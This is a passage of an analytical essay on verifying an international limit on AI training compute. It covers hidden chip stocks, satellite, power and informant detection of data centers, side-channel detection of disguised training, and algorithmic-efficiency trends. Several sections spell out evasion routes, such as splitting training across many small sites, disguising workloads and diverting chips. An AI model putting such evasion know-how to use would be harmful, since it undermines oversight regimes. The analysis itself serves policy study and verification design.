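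China's own production is a larger problem for the count. ChinaTalk estimates that domestic designers account for about 904,000 H100-equivalents, more than three-quarters of them Huawei's. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes advanced chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. Memory has limited production more than wafer capacity has, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and China makes little of it, but Chinese manufacturers are working to make more.

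Chips that SMIC makes for Huawei never cross a border or appear in an American company's accounts. A treaty could put foreign inspectors in SMIC's factories from the day it took effect, but the inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records for earlier production. They could check those records against purchases of equipment and materials, but could hardly work out past production to within a percent. China would have a similar problem with the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips and own far more of them than Chinese companies do.

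### Wear

A hidden stock that receives no new chips will shrink, but the rate is uncertain because few good public figures exist on how long AI chips last. IFP notes that developers have kept using older generations for frontier training for roughly four years. However, they retire chips mostly because better ones come out, and under a halt, better chips would come out slowly or not at all.

Suppose half of the chips in constant use fail within five years. A stock of 200,000 would shrink to 100,000 after five years and 50,000 after ten, and those 50,000 could still exceed MIRI's limit in 14 hours. If only 5 percent failed each year, about 120,000 would be left after ten years. The owner could also keep some chips switched off as spares. Wear therefore helps a halt that lasts for decades much more than it helps Plan A, which is supposed to be finished within about a decade.

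A company could also divert 1,000 chips from a declared data center and report that they had burned out, so inspectors would have to collect the dead chips.

### Consumer graphics cards

Everything so far concerns chips built for data centers. The graphics cards in gaming computers can train AI models too, and manufacturers sell tens of millions of them a year. If 100 million are in use and each has a tenth of an H100's capacity (the low end of MIRI's comparison), together they equal 10 million H100s, half of the 20 million in the count above.

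Most of this capacity is useless for a large training run. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.1 terabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter, to hold the weights and the running calculations for adjusting them. That fits on 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, but it would take 47 consumer cards with 24 gigabytes each. The cards have to exchange data constantly, and they lack the fast links that join H100s, so they would spend much of their time waiting. They also use more electricity for the same work, which makes the site harder to hide. Matching 10,000 H100s with cards a tenth as capable would take 100,000 cards. At 300 watts each, they would draw 30 megawatts, compared with about 10 for the H100s. Training methods that need less communication would reduce the waiting but not the extra power use.

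Registering every card seems impractical because there are too many owners, and they sell cards second-hand or throw them out with the computer. Registering bulk purchases is more realistic. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s equals roughly 48 to 160 consumer cards, which few households own, though a large internet café might. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, points out that Plan A allows for restrictions on consumer computing only if demand for it grows rapidly.

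An evader could get around a rule on bulk purchases by buying in small lots, but matching 1,000 H100s would take between 3,000 and 10,000 cards. At ten cards per buyer, the evader would have to recruit at least 300 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

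## Finding hidden data centers and hidden training runs

An inventory can show that chips are missing but not where they are. Probably only an informant or an inspector would find chips stored in a warehouse. Chips in use are easier to find because a data center needs about a kilowatt for each H100 and turns nearly all of it into heat. One percent of the world's 2025 stock, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 200 megawatts. That much power is hard to miss at one site, but divided among two hundred sites it comes to a megawatt each, which is normal for a large hospital.

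### Methods of searching

| Method | Signal | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, generators, substations | Nobody's |
| Infrared satellite images | Heat from roofs and cooling equipment | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | The state that controls the airspace |
| Power records | Heavy use that stays level day and night | The utility or its government |
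| Intercepted communications | Data traffic and messages between staff | Nobody's, when an intelligence agency does it |
| Purchasing and financial records | Orders for chips and equipment, payments, building permits | Whoever holds the records, unless they are public |
| Informants | What staff, builders and suppliers have seen | Only the informant's, though formal interviews need the host government's consent |
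| Short-notice inspection | The chips themselves | The host government, usually by treaty |

Arms control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for monitoring methods that need no permission, such as satellites and interception. A regime would depend on them most in a country that refused to cooperate.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were 77 to 118 percent of that figure.

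By December 3, 2026, the data center catalog of Epoch AI, a private institute, covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent), up from 15 percent in 2025. Nobody was hiding most of these sites, and the search often began with a tip. For example, a *New York Times* article mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing capacity.

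The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding an unknown one. Its main example is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. Large data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so spotting one early could give governments a year or more to respond. A project that moved into an existing building would give much less warning.

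Photographs can also settle a factual dispute. The AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs taken from an aircraft in 2025 showed 35. If a country closed its airspace, investigators would have to rely on satellites.

Infrared images could show whether a site is operating, which is hard to tell from a photograph of a finished building. The satellite company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters in March 2026. It told DataCentreNews UK that its images capture activity by day and night, and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. Heat alone does not show that a site is used for AI, since steelworks and bakeries also give off heat.

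Power records have a similar weakness. Data centers use electricity at a nearly constant rate, unlike offices and shops, which use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also use it at a nearly constant rate. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Utility records also leave out any electricity a site gets from other sources.

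Intercepting the traffic in and out of a data center is of limited use for detecting a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a run's distinctive traffic passes between chips on the site's internal network, while outside connections carry only occasional downloads and uploads. Messages between the people involved may reveal more, and so may their purchases, because a data center needs transformers and chillers as well as chips. In some countries, the builder must also apply for permits that anyone can read.

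Informants can report things that leave no physical trace, such as what a project is for. Whether anybody talks depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent among 200 people and 18 percent among 20. Fear would lower these figures, and a reward or a safe route abroad would raise them. Baker and colleagues think states could start using whistleblower programs and interviews sooner than other methods, because they need no new technology.

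An inspector who can enter a building at short notice can count the chips in it, so inspection is the best way to check a lead. But it is a slow way to search, and host governments resist it. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to an article in War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the result of technical calculations. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison nevertheless include short-notice inspections.

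### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of three sizes. The last two columns below show how long each would take to reach the training limits in MIRI's treaty and *A Narrow Path*, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*) |
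|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 790 years |

The largest of these sites stands out because it has a lot of cooling for a small building. Ten thousand H100s fit in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is unusual. There are also few sites of that size to check. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, although it probably misses some company-owned and Chinese sites.

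A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with the sort of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers that use at least 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use that much power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that physical detection fails at this size even if the owner doesn't try to hide the data center.

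Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for a dividing line near 10 megawatts includes a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were 20, a classifier with a true detection rate of 86 percent would have had a 5 percent chance of finding them all. With 100 sites, a classifier with a 97 percent rate would have had the same chance. They also give no rate of false matches. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million such buildings would produce a thousand false matches.

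Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study. They think the study is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but that more effort, or the secret capabilities of intelligence agencies, might find smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on larger sites, of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and doubts that analysts could reliably find even those without knowing where to look. The two views are compatible if a classifier can recognize a data center in a picture more easily than an analyst can search a whole country for one.

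A ban becomes much harder to verify as its limit falls. Under *A Narrow Path*, a single site would need more than 10,000 H100s to break the limit within eight years, so the sites that matter most are the easiest for satellites to find. Under MIRI's treaty, one container could break the limit in less than ten months.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely way to hide data centers, though the risk is not zero.

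### Why track chips rather than buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise governments to concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onward and not to count on discovering secret data centers, because small sites are so hard to find. They expect developers will be able to train one model across many sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that had the chips could probably hide each such site. Chips come from a few factories that inspectors could watch. They are also closer than buildings to what the treaty is meant to control, since a building can hold any sort of equipment.

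Scher and Thiergart's advice works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Inspectors would still have to search for existing ones. Scher and Thiergart also want to monitor both chips and data centers, and claim only that monitoring chips is more reliable.

### Forbidden training in declared data centers

Most chips would presumably be in declared data centers, where inspectors could count them. An owner could still use them for forbidden training while claiming to run a chatbot. Inspectors could demand to see the code and data, but companies and armies would object. Several studies published in 2026 tested whether inspectors could tell what chips are doing without reading the code or data.

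Answering a question takes only a forward pass through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and an update of the weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together and stop to exchange results. These steps affect how much power the chips draw.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors already built into Nvidia's chips. They recorded nine readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and taught a program to recognize training from labeled examples. Collecting this telemetry adds almost no overhead and reveals neither the model nor its data. However, software on the owner's machine reports the readings, so the owner could alter them. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs hardware that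 prevents this.

Inspectors could instead bring their own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100, and measured the current ten million times a second. That was fast enough to detect the brief dip in power when training updates a model's weights. The dip doesn't occur when a model is only answering questions.

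Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the program only on declared work. The program raised an alarm at anything else, so the inspector needed no examples of forbidden training.

Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data center would be laborious. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect training instead. In large training runs, power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. The frequency of this cycle drifts, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. They therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar that divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and looks for a strong rhythm that changes only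 gradually from one frame to the next. In their model, serving customers produces no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

| Study | Test conditions | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy over all workloads, with about 3% false positives | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
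| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | At least 99% detected for three of four disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 running a very small model | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
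| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected, at a 1% false-alarm rate | At least 87% of runs detected within a day, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |

These are good results for such a young field, but none comes from a working data center with thousands of chips. The single-chip studies may underestimate how well inspectors could detect training in such a data center, because large runs are harder to disguise. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips together. The simulated facility, however, may make detection look easier than it is, since real ones contain other equipment with a regular cycle. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many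 chips at once.

Kimpson's method also depends on the permitted work being recorded honestly. With one faulty recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm sounds.

Disguising training makes it slower. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a 28 to 69 percent loss in training speed. Kimpson and colleagues found that the disguises that worked best against their meter required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result, although they tested this on a very small model. A project that needed one year might need two or more, giving inspectors more time to find it.

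A more basic difficulty is that all these methods detect training, and most of the proposed treaties permit some training. If a data center may fine-tune a medical model, detecting training there is weak evidence of a violation. The methods are therefore best suited to facilities whose operators have promised to do no training. Scher and Thiergart suggest making that promise easier to check by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an external link that could carry only the text of questions and answers. The group could then serve customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run.

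Where some training is allowed, inspectors have to account for the computation it used. The owner keeps a log of what every chip did, and inspectors check the log by rerunning a sample of the work on machines that both sides trust. They then show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation. Under MIRI's limit, this accounting must be very accurate. Ten thousand H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ useful operations in a year, so even if inspectors explained 99 percent of the chips' time, the remaining 1 percent would be enough for a run slightly above the limit. Under *A Narrow Path*, the same data center could not reach the limit in a year even if inspectors explained nothing. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies this would need.

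### Combining the methods

No single method has to find everything. Suppose that three methods each detect half of all hidden sites and that their failures are independent. The share of sites that all three miss is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5 percent. A fourth method of the same quality would reduce this to about 6 percent. Baker and colleagues build their plan on this principle, with six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement.

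In practice, the methods would share some blind spots. Suppose that one site in five is invisible to all three methods, and that each finds 62.5 percent of the rest. Each method still detects half of all sites, but together they now miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³ ≈ 0.24

or 24 percent, nearly twice as many. Adding more methods with the same blind spot could never bring this below 20 percent. Small size is a likely blind spot, since a small site has less cooling to photograph, uses less electricity and employs fewer people who might talk. A new method is most valuable if it works where the others fail. For example, ground sensors can pick up vibration from cooling equipment in an underground site that satellites cannot see, but someone has to place them nearby.

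The calculation also assumes that inspectors can act on a report from any one method. Governments worried about false accusations may want two methods to agree. If three independent methods each detect half of all sites, requiring at least two to agree would raise the share of missed sites from 12.5 percent to 50 percent.

### Deliberate concealment

The detection rates for data centers come mostly from sites whose owners were not hiding them. Researchers can test a method only on sites they know about, and they are least likely to know about the best-hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies may do much better than public researchers, but they don't publish their success rates.

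This uncertainty affects how much a search that finds nothing should reassure a government. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has hidden a large site. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding such a site if one existed, finding nothing should lower the government's estimate to about 4 percent. If the search had only a 50 percent chance, the estimate should fall to about 18 percent. Public research cannot yet establish which detection rate is closer to the truth.

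## How cheaper computing and better algorithms make hiding easier

Finding 10-megawatt data centers may be enough when an agreement starts, but the resources needed to train a given model keep falling. Better algorithms and data reduce the number of H100-equivalents that a secret project needs. Newer chips provide each H100-equivalent, a fixed unit of computing power, for less money and electricity. Training across distant sites lets a project divide its chips and power use among buildings too small to attract attention, though it doesn't reduce the total it needs of either.

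### Cheaper and more efficient chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI chips gain about 30 percent a year in performance per dollar, and that the leading ones gain about 40 percent a year in performance per watt. Nvidia's B200 roughly fits the second trend. It does the work of 2.5 H100s on about 1.4 times the power, a 75 percent improvement in performance per watt in a little over two years. A project with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about a megawatt with H100s, but less than 600 kilowatts with B200s.

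A regime can do more about this trend than about the other two, because better chips help a secret project only if it can get them. If inspectors control new production, the hidden chips will be no more advanced than those that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. They expect this to change if the computation needed for a violation falls far enough, because simpler chips from a smaller factory would then be enough. Even so, the factory would be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

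### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 is as good as one trained with 10²⁵ in 2024, efficiency has risen tenfold in two years, or 3.2 times a year. These measurements normally include gains from better training data.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to use past models to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. The first tracks how the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. Few models have both a known amount of training computation and a comparable test score, so the trend depends on a handful of points. The second fits an equation relating performance to computation and release date. This uses more of the data but assumes that all developers' methods are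 equally good at any given time, which is false. Estimates for pretraining range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction in required computation per year. The article's guess is 10-fold per year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

Experiments that train models with old and new methods side by side avoid some of these problems. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse data.

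Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important innovations help mainly at large scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older design it replaced. In their smallest comparison, all the improvements they tested together cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. The advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical leading run in 2023, they estimated a total gain since 2012 of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

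MIRI's treaty assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this requirement would fall more slowly if training runs stopped growing, so a hard cap would last longer and a ban on research would be less necessary. Plan A would instead let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought expects this growth to make new large-scale methods easier to discover, and therefore harder to suppress.

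But the small runs in these experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit. A secret project with 10²⁴ FLOP could use everything that made transformers better in 2023. Future innovations might need much more compute than that, and experiments on past ones cannot show whether they will.

The AI company Magic has since matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, according to its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The run cost roughly $500,000 and used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half as much computation as GPT-3 and a sixth of what MIRI would allow.

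*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives another reason to expect better algorithms to keep making hiding easier. Davidson guesses that companies measure a year's progress by how much computation last year's methods would need to match this year's model. In an example with invented numbers, last year's methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match a model that took 3 × 10²⁵, a gain of 3.3 times. Testing the new methods at the previous year's scale reduces the gain to 2.5 times. A project with a fixed stock of chips would keep most, but not all, of the benefit of new algorithms.

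### Has progress accelerated?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

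Loss also falls when a developer trains a larger model or trains it for longer, so this does not show that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects one company catching up, and the curve should flatten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

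Loss also misses gains from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The new data therefore don't give treaty designers a rate to use in forecasts, though they suggest that a rate measured over several years can be a poor guide to the next one.

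### Training across distant sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results at every step, over links far faster than an internet connection. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, cut communication about 500-fold in the company's tests.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, an update compressed to 4 bits per parameter is 35 gigabytes. Sending it at one gigabit a second takes a little under five minutes. If a site trains for an hour between updates and pauses training to send each one, it loses about 7 percent of its time. Receiving other sites' updates adds to this, though a site can keep training during transfers.

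The startup Prime Intellect demonstrated the approach in November 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Training used up to 112 H100s on three continents and kept them busy about 83 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when all the machines were in the United States. In 2025 the company used scattered machines for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters, and volunteers trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about half of MIRI's limit.

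Suppose an evader linked fifty sites of 16 H100s, each small enough to go unregistered under MIRI's draft treaty. One site alone would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. All fifty would need about 45 days, assuming they lost 20 percent of their efficiency by working together. They would count as one illegal cluster under the draft, but inspectors would have to discover that fifty sites, each drawing about 16 kilowatts, were connected.

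Scher and Thiergart expect evaders to use highly distributed training for this reason, even though legal developers would prefer a few large data centers. The drawbacks for the evader are that fifty sites need more people to look after them and that the updates have to travel over outside networks, where an intelligence agency might intercept them. The volume of traffic would not stand out, however, because thirty-five gigabytes an hour is about as much as fifteen high-definition video streams.

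### The expiry argument

If the amount of hardware needed for dangerous AI keeps falling and inspectors cannot find sites below a certain size, the regime will eventually stop working. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy loses its effect its "enforcement breaking point". In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that the end comes when academic-grade hardware is enough to train dangerous AI.

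If the hardware needed falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

ln 10 / ln r

The table starts from a capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly factor r | Source of the rate | Years to reach 10,000 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Illustrative | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
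| 3 | MIRI's assumption | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 4 | Illustrative | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | Epoch AI author's guess, with post-training | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The three rates that are not illustrative describe a world without a treaty. If the project can also get new chips, its electricity use falls faster than the table shows. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year and chip performance per watt rises 40 percent a year, the power needed falls 2.9-fold a year, or tenfold in just over two years.

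Chip failures do little to limit what a hidden stock can do. If half the chips fail every five years, the stock loses 13 percent of its capacity a year, which a 15 percent annual gain in algorithmic efficiency would offset. If algorithms became 2.1 times as efficient each year, 10,000 hidden H100s that shrank to 2,500 over a decade could still do work that would have taken about four million H100s at the start.

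### Can a regime outlast the trends?

The best reply is that the regime partly controls r. The measured rates come from years when companies spent heavily on research and trained ever larger models. A halt would stop the large training runs, and restrictions on research might slow the remaining progress. In the table, 1,000 H100-equivalents become sufficient eight years later if r is 1.5 instead of 4.

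There is disagreement about how much research would slow without large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. But in 2017, Google researchers trained the larger version of the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days. Lorica, summarizing Anthropic's concerns about a limit on pretraining, notes that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Under MIRI's proposed halt, people could still run existing AI models, some of which might help find such methods unless inspectors prevented it.

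Detection also improves, and a secret project has to avoid discovery for as long as it waits. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden stock in any given year, the stock has an 11 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years. This strongly favors the regime as long as the annual chance stays at 20 percent, but an evader who needs less hardware each year can lower it by abandoning the riskiest sites. At r = 2.1, inspectors who can find 10-megawatt sites today would have to find 1-megawatt sites in three years and 0.1-megawatt sites in six to keep up, even if chips became no more efficient. Sharper satellite images won't help much in finding 0.1-megawatt sites.

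A regime may also achieve its purpose before it expires. Alexander wants Plan A to do so within a decade or two. He thinks some cheap measures could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but that stopping it entirely might require interventions that seem authoritarian or a general slowdown in economic progress. *A Narrow Path* aims for twenty years, and even at r = 1.5 the computation needed for a given capability would fall 3,300-fold in that time. Its ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 3 × 10²³, below MIRI's current limit, to keep forbidding the same capability.

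The computation needed for a given capability cannot keep falling forever. Nobody knows where the minimum lies, but the human brain is evidence that it could be low. Joe Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain's abilities. Over thirty years, that is about 10²⁴ operations, the same as MIRI's limit. The comparison leaves out what evolution contributed, which might take a lot of computation to reproduce.

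MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the danger level, since models trained with more compute already exist and are not superintelligent. How long the limit would last depends on the size of that gap. If superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough after about 23 years if the compute required fell by a factor of 1.5 each year (r = 1.5), or after less than seven years if it fell by a factor of 4 (r = 4).

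## Restricting AI know-how and monitoring researchers

A compute limit stays effective for longer if nobody discovers how to train AI with less compute, so MIRI's draft treaty bans certain research as well as large training runs. Its term "restricted research" covers work that would make AI more capable, make training more efficient, or weaken verification, such as better methods of training across distant sites. One of the treaty's designers at MIRI admits that they still lack a good, specific definition. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leaves the definition open and examines how governments could check compliance with whichever one they chose.

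### What governments can still contain

| Kind of know-how | Example | How it spreads | What a regime could still contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | The transformer | Anyone can read about them | Only future publications |
| Trade secrets | A company's unpublished training recipe | Leaks, theft, staff changing jobs | Some of them, for a while |
| Tacit skill | Sensing why a large training run is going wrong | Practice, or working beside an expert | Much of it, while it remains rare |
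| Trained weights | A company's best internal model | Copying a file | Weights that nobody has published or stolen |

A secret project could already learn much of what it needs from published methods. Meta and DeepSeek described in detail how they trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and a treaty can't make those papers secret again. Scher expects that if companies stopped publishing and leaking, outsiders would be limited to what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. But AI trade secrets are hard to guard because one may be a single idea that an employee can remember. Model weights are far too large to memorize, but Scher doubts that corporate security could keep them from a well-resourced state.

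Tacit skill is knowledge that people cannot fully write down, so they learn it by practice or from someone who has it. This kind of skill may be getting easier to steal. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that companies are recording more of their working knowledge in digital form so that AI agents can use it. A thief who once got only blueprints might now also get the engineers' troubleshooting notes.

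### How much computing research needs

Controls on chips would probably only partly control AI research, because much of it doesn't need large clusters. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then used the original paper for each one to add up the computation in its experiments and note the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s.

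The median innovation required around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in less than four days at 40 percent utilization. The same eight chips could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in about three and a half hours. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and about two-thirds of the innovations needed less hardware than that.

These figures leave out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the later testing of ideas at scale, and failed experiments, which rarely appear in papers. But researchers who were short of chips would presumably have used them more carefully. Barnett does not count post-training work, which has generally needed less computation.

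Among innovations that took significant computation to develop, the total computation required grew 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, Barnett projects that the median innovation in 2028 will require 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. An evader would then need a one-megawatt site for about a month to develop a typical innovation, rather than a single machine for a few days. That would help inspectors, although sites of that size are still hard to find, and a halt might push researchers toward ideas they could test with little computation.

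### How many people matter

Estimates of how many people to monitor depend on which skills count as relevant. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

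One MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that if the top 500 people stopped, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present rate. MIRI assumes that the computation needed for a given capability currently falls tenfold in about two years. At a third of that rate, it would take a little over six. Two large governments could easily keep track of 500 people, but this would delay each tenfold reduction by only about four years unless they restrained many others too.

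Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10 percent would stretch those two years to about 21. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. A government running a secret project could also order its scientists to work on it and protect them from prosecution.

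### How inspectors might monitor research

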